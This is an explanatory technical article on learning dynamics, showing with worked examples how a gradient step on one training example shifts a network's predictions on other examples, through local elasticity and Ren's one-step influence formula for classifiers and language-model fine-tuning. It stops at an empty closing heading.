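# How a gradient step on one example changes a network's predictions on other examples

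## What a gradient step is and why it reaches other examples

Learning dynamics is the study of how a model's predictions change during training. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, to mean how learning particular training examples influences predictions on other examples. This influence occurs because a neural network does not store each thing it learns in a separate place.

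A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. It takes an input, such as an image, and computes an output, such as a guess at what the image shows, and the same parameters serve for every input. Training fits the parameters to a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with the desired output. A loss function scores the mismatch on an example: close to zero for a good prediction, large for a bad one. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. Moving all the parameters a short way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on that example. With parameters θ and loss L, the rule is

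θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

where the learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the length of the move. One application of the rule is a gradient step.

Plain gradient descent averages the gradient over the whole training set before every step. Training sets are too large for that, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch or even one example. Ren notes in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) that a single SGD step is noisy and may fail to lower the total loss, but it takes far less computation, and the noise tends to average out over many steps. Part of this apparent noise is influence between examples, because a step that improves the prediction on one example can worsen the prediction on another.

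The updating example is the one whose gradient determines the step, and the observed example is any other example on which we measure the prediction. In *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, He and Su (2019) ask in nearly these terms how far, and in which direction, one step on the updating example moves the prediction on the observed example. This movement is the one-step influence, and its sum over many training steps is the accumulated influence.

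### A linear model worked by hand

With a two-parameter linear model, we can follow every number in a gradient step. The input is a pair x = (x₁, x₂), the parameters are a pair w = (w₁, w₂), and the prediction is f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The loss is ½(f − y)², where y is the desired output. The parameters start at w = (0, 0), so the model predicts 0 for every input. We then take one step with learning rate 0.1 on the example x = (1, 2), y = 1.

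Before the step the loss is 0.5. Its slope with respect to the prediction is f − y = −1. The prediction in turn rises by x₁ for each unit of w₁ and by x₂ for each unit of w₂, so the gradient with respect to w is (f − y)·x = (−1, −2). The step gives

w_new = (0, 0) − 0.1 · (−1, −2) = (0.1, 0.2).

The prediction at the trained point is now 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, halfway to the target, and the loss has dropped to 0.125. A learning rate of 0.2 would have hit the target exactly, while a rate of 0.5 would have overshot to 2.5 and raised the loss above its starting value, to 1.125.

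The step has also changed the function everywhere else:

| Observed point | Distance from (1, 2) | Inner product with (1, 2) | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the trained point | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (10, 0) | 9.2 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (2, −1) | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | 4.5 | −5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The prediction at the distant point (10, 0) moved twice as far as the prediction at the point that the step was meant to correct. The much nearer point (2, −1) did not move at all, because it lies at a right angle to (1, 2) as seen from the origin. The point opposite the trained one moved by the same amount the other way. All four results follow from one expression for the change at an observed point x′:

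change at x′ = −η · (f(x) − y) · (x·x′).

The first two factors, the learning rate and the error on the updating example, are the same for every observed point. Only the inner product x·x′ depends on the observed point. It does not measure distance, and moving the observed point farther out along the same axis, to (100, 0), would raise the change to 10.

A step on one example changes predictions on others because the examples share parameters. The step raised w₁ because the first coordinate of the updating example was 1, and at (10, 0) the model multiplies w₁ by ten. Whether this change helps depends on the correct output at (10, 0). Suppose it is 0. The model was right there before the step and now has a loss of 0.5, as large as its initial loss on the updating example. A step on (10, 0) with learning rate 0.01 changes w to (0, 0.2) and restores the prediction of 0, but it also lowers the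 prediction at (1, 2) from 0.5 to 0.4. If the two steps keep alternating at these rates, the parameters approach w = (0, 0.5), which fits both examples perfectly.

Most linear models also add a constant b, the bias, to every prediction. If b starts at 0 and the same step updates it, b becomes 0.1, and the predictions at the first three points in the table become 0.6, 1.1 and 0.1. The prediction at the perpendicular point, (2, −1), now changes too. For a linear model with a bias, He and Su derive the ratio of the change at the observed point x′ to the change at the updating point x as (x·x′ + 1)/(‖x‖² + 1), where ‖x‖ is the length of x. In the example, this ratio is 11/6 for (10, 0) and 1/6 for (2, −1).

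For a network with nonlinear units, an inner product of two gradients, one for each example, replaces the inner product of the two inputs. It depends on the current parameters, so it can change during training. He and Su found that in such networks, a gradient step on one example tends to have less effect on the prediction for another example when the two are less similar. They named this property local elasticity.

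### From logits to log-probabilities

The linear model predicts a single number. A classifier, which has to choose among several classes, produces one raw score for each class, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one logit lowers the probabilities of the other classes. If the third logit rises from 0 to 1 and the other two stay the same, the probabilities become about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

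The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. For an example with one correct class, this is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that class. With the first set of probabilities, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The loss is zero only when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The target may also be a distribution over classes, in which case the loss is the average of minus the log-probability of each class, weighted by the target's probabilities.

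The logarithm of a probability, the log-probability, is also the natural scale for measuring influence. Ren tracks how much the step changes the log-probability on the observed example. On this scale, a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 0.25 to 0.5, since both are doublings. This makes changes in very unlikely outputs visible, which matters for language models because nearly every complete answer is very unlikely.

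### Answers as sequences of tokens

A language model is a classifier applied over and over. It works on text cut into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these into a distribution over the next token. The probability of an answer y with tokens y₁ to y_L, given a prompt x, is a product:

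π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. An answer of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training on an answer usually means minimising the negative of that sum.

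During this training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the dataset's answer, even if it would have written something different. This is called teacher forcing. One step on one answer therefore combines the gradients of many next-token predictions, one for each position.

The sum also lets us study influence token by token. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) study how an update on one token changes the log-probability of another, with each token conditioned on the text before it. To first order, this change is the learning rate times the inner product of two gradients, the same form as in the linear model, and the changes add up across the tokens of an answer. They chose this level because an average over a whole answer can hide a strong interaction between a few of its tokens.

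In a classifier the observed example is usually another input, but in a language model it can also be another answer to the same prompt. A gradient step on one answer to a question also changes the probabilities the model assigns to a paraphrase of that answer, a wrong answer and a string of nonsense.

### Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the source of the answers

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further for a narrower purpose. Asked for the capital of France, a pretrained model may continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with given answers, to raise the probability of those answers. It uses the same loss function as pretraining but sums it only over the answer's tokens, so that the model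 learns to write answers and not user questions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The loss doesn't target any particular wrong answer, so the probabilities of other answers change only through the softmax and the shared parameters.

Preference training uses prompts that each have two answers, a preferred one that a human or another model judged better and a rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the effect as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of unfavoured ones. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In both methods, some updates are meant to make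 an answer less likely, which is never a direct aim of SFT.

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a distribution over possible answers. Training data are on-policy if the current model produced them and off-policy if they came from another source, such as a human writer, a different model or a much older version of the same one. Lambert warns that usage varies. In reinforcement learning proper, on-policy data come from exactly the current parameters, so they are out of date after a single step. Writers on preference training often also use the term for answers that the model generated before preference training began. Whether data are on-policy or off-policy matters for one-step influence because most answers sampled from a model have an appreciable probability at each token under that model, while a collected dataset may contain answers that the model would almost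 never write.

Training data can also fall between off-policy and fully on-policy. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Llama and Qwen language models of up to 8 billion parameters on answers from a larger model, answers the model wrote before training, and new answers it wrote at the start of each pass through the data. Answers written before training were not enough to protect performance on other tasks, but new answers at each pass, which they call approximately on-policy, substantially reduced the damage.

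### Why look at single steps

Much of learning theory studies models that have been trained from random initialisation until they stop changing. This can miss what happens during training. In the linear example, the final parameters (0, 0.5) fit both examples, but they don't show that the first step on (1, 2) ruined the prediction at (10, 0).

In Ren's example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" on an image of a 9, but barely changed the prediction on an image of a 0. This difference can't be predicted from the minimum of the loss, where every training image gets its own label with certainty. Ren used an unusually large learning rate to make the differences visible, so the demonstration is better evidence of which predictions move, and in which direction, than of how much a normal step would move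 them.

Fine-tuning suits the close-up view particularly well. It starts from a pretrained model whose predictions already matter to its users, and it usually stops long before the parameters converge. Its steps are also short. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning typically uses far fewer tokens than pretraining and a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller. In OLMo 2, an openly documented language model, the learning rate peaked at 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in supervised fine-tuning. For a short step, a first-order calculation like the one for the linear model is a good approximation even in a large network, because the terms it leaves out shrink with the square of the learning rate.

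These "few steps" can still number in the thousands. Lambert puts a good supervised dataset at around a million prompts, and one pass through it at OLMo 2's batch size of 256 takes about 3,900 steps. He also reports that developers are rapidly increasing the computing power they use for the reinforcement learning stages. Ren accepts that the neglected terms can matter over a long run, and claims the first-order calculation is accurate only over one step or a short stretch of training.

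## Local elasticity, or influence that fades as examples differ

He and Su call a classifier locally elastic at its current parameters if a step on x changes the prediction at x′ by a relatively large amount when x and x′ are similar, and by a relatively small amount when they are not. An Egyptian cat and a Persian cat count as similar, while a German shepherd and a trailer truck count as dissimilar. A locally elastic classifier would not behave like the linear example, where one step on the point (1, 2) moved the prediction at (10, 0) twice as far as the prediction at (1, 2) itself.

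The effect of a gradient step is local if it is large near the updating example and small far away, and elastic if it fades gradually with distance. A method that applied every correction to all points within a fixed radius, and to none beyond it, would be local but not elastic. The definition doesn't require the change to improve predictions. The MNIST step that pushed the prediction for an image of a 9 toward "4" fits the definition well, even though it made that prediction worse.

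### Two measures of influence

He and Su's first measure, relative similarity, compares the change at the observed example with the change at the updating example:

S_rel(x, x′) = |change in f at x′| / |change in f at x|.

A value of 0.3 means the prediction at x′ moved 30% as far as the prediction at x. The measure depends on which example the step is taken on. In the linear model, a step on (1, 2) gives a relative similarity of 2 at (10, 0), while a step on (10, 0) gives 0.1 at (1, 2).

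Their second measure, kernelised similarity, divides by the strength of the push that the step applied:

S_ker(x, x′) = (f(x′) before − f(x′) after) / (η · ∂L/∂f),

where ∂L/∂f is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction at x. In the linear example the denominator is 0.1 · (−1) = −0.1 and the prediction at (10, 0) rose from 0 to 1, so the kernelised similarity is −1/−0.1 = 10, the inner product of the two inputs. In a nonlinear network with a small learning rate, it is approximately the inner product of the gradients of f at the two examples. It is therefore nearly symmetric, and unlike relative similarity it keeps its sign.

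An inner product falls steadily with distance only under a condition. If φ(x) is the gradient of f at x, and d is the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′), then

2 · S_ker(x, x′) ≈ ‖φ(x)‖² + ‖φ(x′)‖² − d².

A larger distance means a lower similarity when all gradients have about the same length, but when one gradient is much longer than the others, as at (10, 0), its length can outweigh the distance. He and Su suggest that this is one reason it helps to normalise the data by rescaling inputs to a common range.

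### Distance along a curve

The cleanest test uses data with known geometry. He and Su built two such datasets in three dimensions. In the first, each class is a closed curve that winds around a ring, and in the second, each class lies on a folded strip, with one strip nested inside the other. They measured the distance between two points of the same class along the curve or strip (the geodesic distance), because a straight line would cut through regions with no data.

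They then measured the correlation between distance and relative similarity in two kinds of network of the same size. One used ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The other had no nonlinearity, so its prediction was a linear function of the input. The correlation was −0.97 on the curves and −0.92 on the strips for the ReLU networks, compared with −0.48 and −0.14 for the linear networks. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfectly straight falling line. The effect does not require ReLU, since a network with sigmoid units, which bend smoothly, reached −0.99 on the curves.

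The comparison is somewhat biased against the linear networks because relative similarity ignores the sign of a change. Both shapes surround the origin, and a step in a linear model moves the prediction at the opposite point about as far as at the trained point, but in the other direction. Relative similarity therefore scores the opposite point as strongly influenced. With the sign kept, the linear change would fall steadily along the curve. The linear model still changes a distant prediction, however, which a local method should avoid. On the curves, the average relative change was 0.44 for the nonlinear network and 0.68 for the linear one.

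### Shared neurons

A network with one hidden layer shows where the difference comes from. Its prediction is

f(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ · ReLU(wᵣ·x + bᵣ),

where each neuron r has trainable weights wᵣ, a trainable bias bᵣ and a fixed output sign aᵣ of +1 or −1. A neuron is active at x if its raw input wᵣ·x + bᵣ is positive.

Suppose we take a step on x. A neuron that is inactive at x has a gradient of zero, so the step leaves it alone. For an active neuron, the step shifts the weights by −η · ∂L/∂f · aᵣ · x and the bias by −η · ∂L/∂f · aᵣ. These shifts change the neuron's raw input at x′ by −η · ∂L/∂f · aᵣ · (x·x′ + 1). If the neuron is inactive at x′, its output there stays at zero. If it is active, the change passes through, and the second multiplication by aᵣ cancels the sign. Every neuron active at both inputs therefore contributes the same amount:

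change at x′ = −η · ∂L/∂f · (x·x′ + 1) · (number of neurons active at both).

The change at x itself follows by setting x′ = x. Dividing one by the other gives the signed version of relative similarity:

(x·x′ + 1)/(‖x‖² + 1) · (neurons active at both)/(neurons active at x).

The first factor is the ratio for a linear model with a bias, and the second comes from the nonlinearity. Suppose x has length 1, x·x′ is 0.5, and 1,000 neurons are active at x, 600 of which are also active at x′. The linear ratio is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the ReLU network's ratio is 0.75 · 0.6 = 0.45. If the two inputs shared only 100 active neurons, the ReLU ratio would be 0.075.

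This calculation assumes that the weights are random draws from a normal distribution and that almost no neuron switches on or off during the step. He and Su offer it as intuition and leave a rigorous treatment to later work. On the synthetic curves, they did find a correlation of −0.97 between the overlap of two points' patterns of active neurons and the straight-line distance between the points.

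Under the same formula, influence can also grow with distance. Take x′ = 10x, which lies in the same direction as x but ten times as far from the origin. The linear factor becomes 11/2 = 5.5. With random weights, about 78% of the neurons active at x are also active at x′, so the ratio is still about 4.3. The shared-neuron factor weakens influence between inputs that point in different directions, but does little when one input is much larger. This small network is therefore local only if its inputs have similar lengths, which agrees with He and Su's remark on normalisation.

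Su (2021), in *Neurashed*, applies the idea to deep networks with a simplified model in which nodes stand for features instead of neurons. An image activates a pathway of features from simple to complex, and a step strengthens every feature on that pathway. A leopard shares more of its pathway with a tiger than with a brown bear, so a step on a leopard changes the tiger's logits more than the bear's. Su found the same kind of ordering among these three animals in VGG-19, a pretrained image classifier, using a version of relative similarity that compares the overall size of the change in the logits. The pathways are still a metaphor, and Su leaves open which part of a real network would correspond to a feature node.

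### Finding classes that the network never saw

Photographs and handwritten digits have no known curve along which to measure distance, so He and Su asked whether measurements of influence between images could reveal groups that the training labels hid. They took 1,000 primary images, 500 from each of two classes such as 5 and 8, and gave them all the same label. They gave the opposite label to 1,000 auxiliary images from one or two other classes. The network learned to separate primary from auxiliary images without any labels distinguishing the 5s from the 8s.

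After a warm-up that brought the weights close to their optimum, He and Su ran one more training pass with one image per step. At each step on a primary image, they recorded how the predictions changed on all 1,000 primary images. These changes filled one row of a table of influence, which they then made symmetric. They split the images into two groups with K-means, which assigns each item to the group with the nearest centre. When they used kernelised similarity, they used the kernel version of K-means instead. Random guessing would sort about 50% of the images correctly.

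They chose the six pairs of digits from MNIST that plain K-means found hardest. With squared error as the loss, the percentages of correctly sorted images were:

| Pair of digits | K-means on the images | Linear network, kernelised | ReLU network, relative | ReLU network, kernelised | Convolutional network, kernelised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 64.1 |
| 4 and 9 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 63.8 | 69.5 |
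| 7 and 9 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 91.3 |
| 5 and 9 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 89.3 | 67.8 | 97.6 |
| 3 and 5 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| 3 and 8 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 74.7 | 78.8 | 87.4 |

Kernelised similarity from the ReLU network beat K-means on all six pairs, by 2 to 21 percentage points. The linear network did no better than K-means. The convolutional network, whose units scan small patches of an image, averaged 81%, compared with 60% for K-means. Relative similarity was less reliable, and on the pair 3 and 5 it was no better than guessing.

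The results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, were much weaker. K-means scored between 50.3% and 52.4% on the six chosen pairs. Relative similarity from the ReLU network with squared error, which He and Su rate as the best method there, ranged from 50.2% on cars and horses to 63.0% on cars and birds. It averaged 55.5%, only about two points above the linear network's 53.6%, and the linear network scored more than six points higher on cars and horses. These figures only modestly support a sharp divide between linear and nonlinear networks on photographs.

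He and Su also tried ResNet-152, a much deeper network already trained on the ImageNet photographs. They took single gradient steps on images of 50 tabby cats and measured how much the predictions changed on images of 25 tiger cats and 25 warplanes. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The predictions on tiger cats changed significantly more than those on warplanes (p = 0.0007). In one case the change was 0.03 on a tiger cat and 0.002 on a warplane, even though the warplane image was closer to the tabby image in pixel values.

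The significance test supports local elasticity, but the average of He and Su's own measure from the same experiment does not. The average relative similarity to the tabby cats was 4.4 for tiger cats and 6.6 for warplanes. This may be because a few steps barely changed the prediction for the updating image itself, which can make an average of ratios very large. He and Su do not discuss the conflict.

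### How the pattern develops during training

He and Su defined their measures for a network with a single output. In *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) extended relative similarity to classifiers with several classes and tracked it during training. They computed the KL divergence between the class probabilities before and after each step, and divided its value at the observed example by its value at the updating example. They averaged this ratio over all pairs drawn from 20 images of one class and 20 of another.

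They tracked the new measure in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they trained a fresh network on only the three classes that an initial network had recognised most accurately. For every pair of classes, influence within a class exceeded influence between classes. Influence within a class stayed roughly constant, while influence between classes kept falling. The gap opened early, well before accuracy reached its final level.

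The older measure showed no such separation on the same networks. Dan and colleagues conclude that their measure is more accurate, but some of its sharper contrast may come from how KL divergence weights changes. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so a prediction that moves half as far as another scores about a quarter as much. It also gives extra weight to changes in unlikely classes. They used only the easiest classes, so the size of the gap may not carry over to classes that the network confuses.

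Dan and colleagues studied regression, where the network predicts a number, by training a five-layer network to predict the sum of the absolute values of 50 random inputs. Throughout training, relative similarity tended to fall as the distance between inputs grew. But its overall level rose quickly while the loss was falling fast and then stayed high. A step late in training therefore changed distant predictions more than a step at the start did, whereas in the classifiers, influence between classes fell over time.

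The late phase is easy to understand for a single ReLU unit. Dan and colleagues prove that if the ideal unit is active at both x and x′, then from some point in training onwards relative similarity is at least |x·x′|/‖x‖². This is the ratio for a linear model without a bias, because a ReLU unit active at both inputs acts as a linear function there. In their ten-dimensional simulation, every coordinate of x was 10 and every coordinate of x′ was about 14.1. The bound was 1.4, and the measured ratio settled close to it.

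### Similar by whose standard

All these results depend on a notion of similarity, which depends on the task as well as on the images. Chen, He and Su (2020), in *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel*, use the example of one picture that contains a dog and a chair and another that contains a dog and a bench. The two pictures belong to the same class if the network is separating dogs from cats, but to different classes if it is separating chairs from benches.

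Their example also explains why trained weights show more local elasticity than random ones. Before training, the weights contain no information about the labels, so the inner product of the two pictures' gradients has the same expected value whichever task comes next, and that value can't suit both tasks. Training makes the weights, and therefore the gradients, depend on the labels. In a two-layer network, Chen and colleagues found that similarity within a class grew relative to similarity between classes, whether the labels were cat and dog or bench and chair.

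The clustering results are consistent with this. With random weights, kernelised similarity from He and Su's ReLU network averaged 60.4% over the six pairs of digits, the same as K-means on the raw images. With trained weights it averaged 69.6% and improved on every pair, rising from 50.4% to 71.0% on 5 and 8. Their relative similarity results include an exception, a fall from 58.5% to 50.3% on 3 and 5, which contradicts their statement that trained weights always do better.

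The claim of local elasticity risks being circular if similarity is measured from the trained network. For a short step, the change at x′ is proportional to the inner product of the two gradients. If two examples count as similar because this inner product is large, a step on one will change the prediction on the other, whatever the network has learned. This follows from calculus and also holds for the linear model. Local elasticity is an empirical claim only when similarity is defined some other way.

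He and Su's best experiments meet this condition. They fixed the geodesic distances before training, and in the clustering test they withheld the digit classes from the network. But they used knowledge of those classes to choose the auxiliary images, which indirectly gave the network some of the withheld information. To separate 5s from 8s, they chose 3s and 9s because 3s resemble 8s and 9s resemble 5s, and relative similarity then sorted 75.9% of the images correctly. Their five other choices of auxiliary digits gave between 51.2% and 60.6%.

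Dan and colleagues' classifiers are a weaker test in this respect, because similarity was judged by the same class labels that the network was learning. We can still learn something about the steps themselves from their result, especially since the gap appears so early. Their general hypothesis is harder to refute, because it holds that influence tends to fall with distance under some measure, and that measure can depend on the features the network has learned. One could therefore choose the measure after the fact to fit the observed influence. He and Su accept that a rigorous definition would need a meaningful measure of similarity and might have to allow for cases where influence does not fall steadily.

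### Where locality fails

Several common choices weaken the effect. Without normalised data, kernelised similarity from He and Su's ReLU network did worse on all six pairs of digits, and on 5 and 8 it fell from 71.0% to 51.4%. With cross-entropy instead of squared error, relative similarity never got above 55.7%. A three-layer residual network, in which connections skip over layers, also did poorly on most pairs, and He and Su concluded that it did not seem to capture local elasticity. Dan and colleagues found a clear pattern in the much deeper ResNet-18, but they used a different measure and loss. He and Su's result may therefore come from their particular small network or from how they measured it, so it is weak evidence that residual networks in general lack local elasticity.

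A network can also be locally elastic and still forget. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) studies catastrophic forgetting, the drastic loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. It splits local elasticity into two conditions on the inner product of gradients. The product must be nonzero at the example being trained on, so that the step can correct the error there, and close to zero at dissimilar examples. In the paper's experiments, standard networks did not meet the second condition well enough to prevent forgetting.

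A long-standing remedy is to make representations sparse, so that each input activates only a few units. This works for a linear model on fixed sparse features, because two dissimilar inputs usually share almost no active features and the inner product is near zero. Lan and colleagues show that sparsity is not enough when the hidden layer is also trainable. The inner product then has a second part, which depends on the units' slopes at the two inputs instead of their outputs. A tanh unit, for example, outputs 0 when its raw input is 0, but its slope is steepest there, so it can still carry influence from one example to another while contributing nothing to the prediction.

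Lan and colleagues therefore designed a unit whose output and slope both vanish over most of its range:

Elephant(x) = h / (1 + |x/a|^d).

Here h sets the height of a flat-topped bump, a sets its width, and d sets the steepness of its sides. A raw input far from zero produces almost no output and almost no slope, so a step at one input has little effect through that unit on inputs that fall outside the bump. They report that replacing the usual functions with this one made reinforcement-learning agents more resistant to forgetting, on tasks ranging from simple control problems to Atari games. The benefit remained even when the agents could store and replay many past examples.

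The same two conditions also limit how local a network should be. If the inner product were zero at every example except the one used for the update, a step would cause no forgetting, but nothing learned from one example would carry over to the next. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) links local elasticity to models of how a classifier's features for different classes separate during training. That separation requires examples of the same class to keep influencing one another.

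## The one-step influence formula

For a network with a single output, a small step on x changes the prediction at x′ in proportion to the inner product of two gradients. A classifier has V logits, one per class, so a step on x changes a whole list of V log-probabilities at x′. Ren's formula for this list is

change in log p(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y),

where y is the correct class of the updating example x. G is the prediction gap, the push that the loss applies to the logits at x. K is the similarity term, which carries this push over to the logits at x′. A is the normalisation term, which turns the changes in the logits into changes in log-probability. Ren compares the calculation to the analysis of forces in mechanics, with G as the force.

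### Deriving the formula

Let d be the number of parameters. For a small change in the parameters, the log-probabilities at x′ change by approximately their slopes times that change:

change in log p(x′) ≈ [∂ log p(x′)/∂θ] · (θ_new − θ).

The bracket is a table with V rows and d columns. Each entry gives the rate at which one class's log-probability changes with one parameter. A gradient step on x sets the second factor:

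θ_new − θ = −η · ∇L(x, y).

The parameters affect the log-probabilities at x′ only through the logits at x′. If J(x′) is the V × d table of slopes of these logits, the chain rule gives

∂ log p(x′)/∂θ = [∂ log p/∂z at x′] · J(x′).

In the same way, the parameters affect the loss at x only through the logits at x, so

∇L(x, y) = J(x)ᵀ · [∂L/∂z at x],

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Putting the pieces together gives

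change in log p(x′) ≈ −η · [∂ log p/∂z at x′] · [J(x′) J(x)ᵀ] · [∂L/∂z at x].

The three bracketed terms are A, K and G. Their shapes don't depend on the number of parameters, so any network with ten classes has a 10 × 10 matrix K for each pair of inputs.

| Factor | Depends on | Shape | Formula with cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, normalisation | the observed prediction | V × V | I − 1pᵀ, with p = p(x′) |
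| K, similarity | both inputs and the current parameters | V × V | J(x′) J(x)ᵀ |
| G, prediction gap | the updating prediction and its label | V × 1 | p − e_y, with p = p(x) |

Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones, and e_y is a column with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

The only approximation is in the first line, which leaves out terms that grow with the square of the parameter change. Ren gives their size as O(η² · ‖J(x)‖² · ‖G‖²), where ‖J(x)‖ is the largest factor by which J(x) can stretch a vector. With cross-entropy, ‖G‖ is at most √2. Ren argues that ‖J(x)‖ is also bounded in practice, because training does not diverge and practitioners often clip gradients (cap their length). The error is then of order η², so halving the learning rate cuts the error to about a quarter, while the predicted change halves.

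This limits the absolute error, but not the error relative to the predicted change. When K is close to zero, the neglected terms can be larger than the predicted change. We can therefore use the formula to predict that a step barely affects a dissimilar example, but it is much less reliable for predicting the direction of this small effect.

### What each factor does

The prediction gap G is the predicted probabilities minus the target, and its entries sum to zero. Because the step goes against the gradient, it pushes the correct logit up and each wrong logit down in proportion to the probability the model gives that class. Once the model has learned x well, G is nearly zero, so another step on x has little effect on any prediction.

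G has this simple form only with cross-entropy. With squared error between probabilities and target, the gradient also includes the softmax's derivative, which makes it small when the model is confidently wrong. Ren's expression for that case is an approximation because it keeps only the derivative of each probability with respect to its own logit. Unlike the entries of the exact gradient, its entries do not generally sum to zero.

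K is the matrix version of the inner product of gradients. Its entry in row i and column j measures how far a push on logit j at x moves logit i at x′. For a linear classifier without biases, in which each class has its own weights, K is (x·x′)I, so a push on one class's logit at x moves only that class's logit at x′. In a deep network, the classes share most of their parameters, so the off-diagonal entries can also be nonzero.

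Ren summarises the strength of K by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This loses the direction of the influence. For example, 0.6 · I and −0.6 · I have the same norm, but the first preserves the direction of a push while the second reverses it.

The matrix A comes from the softmax, which depends only on the differences between logits. Multiplying a list of logit changes by A subtracts their average, weighted by the probabilities at x′, from each change. A class's log-probability rises if its logit change is greater than this average.

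### An example with three classes

Suppose a model predicts (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) on the updating example, whose correct class is 1, and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) on the observed example. Let η = 0.1 and K = 0.6 · I, as in a linear classifier whose two inputs have an inner product of 0.6.

The prediction gap is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). Multiplying it by −0.1 · 0.6 gives the changes in the observed logits, (+0.048, −0.030, −0.018). Their average, weighted by the observed probabilities, is

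0.1 · 0.048 + 0.7 · (−0.030) + 0.2 · (−0.018) = −0.0198.

Subtracting this average gives the changes in log-probability:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap at x | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Change in logit at x′ | +0.048 | −0.030 | −0.018 |
| Predicted change in log-probability at x′ | +0.0678 | −0.0102 | +0.0018 |
| Exact change in log-probability at x′ | +0.0675 | −0.0105 | +0.0015 |

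Class 3 becomes slightly more likely even though the step lowered its logit, because that logit fell by only 0.018 while the weighted average of the logit changes was −0.0198. The average is this low because class 2 holds 70% of the probability at x′ and its logit fell further. If the model had given each class a probability of one third at x′, the weighted average would have been zero, and the log-probability of class 3 would have fallen by 0.018. The same step can therefore raise a class's probability on one observed example and lower it on another, even when K is the same.

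The approximation can fail when the learning rate is large. With a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.018 for class 3, but recomputing the softmax with the new logits gives a fall of 0.014. The logits of a linear classifier change by exactly the predicted amount, so this error comes entirely from the curvature of the softmax. A deep network adds further error because its logits are also curved functions of the parameters.

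### Why learning a "4" affects a "9"

All three factors help explain Ren's MNIST demonstration, in which learning a 4 moved the prediction on a 9 toward "4" but hardly changed the prediction on a 0. At the updating image, G pushes the logit for "4" up and the others down. The network's gradients on a 4 and a 9 are similar, so K carries much of this push to the 9. The push raises the logit for "4" there too, because the formula doesn't use the observed image's label. K is much smaller between a 4 and a 0, so little of the push reaches the 0.

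These pairings can explain more than one step only if the pattern in K lasts. Ren tracked the average norm of K between digit classes over about 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. After a messy first 30 epochs, the norms still changed a lot, but the ranking of the classes by how strongly a given digit influenced them stayed relatively stable. Strongly linked pairs included 4 and 9, and 5 and 8.

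A step on a 4 can affect a 9 differently than a step on a 9 affects a 4, because A and G depend on which image is trained on. Swapping the two images only transposes K, so its norm stays the same.

Ren's explanations mostly rely on this stable ranking, which is a weaker condition than a constant K. The evidence here is a set of curves for class averages on simple images, so it does not show that the ranking of individual images is stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) credits Ren and Sutherland with confirming the same assumption for language-model fine-tuning. The one-step formula does not need this assumption, because K can be recomputed at the current parameters at each step.

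### Influence functions, TracIn and stiffness

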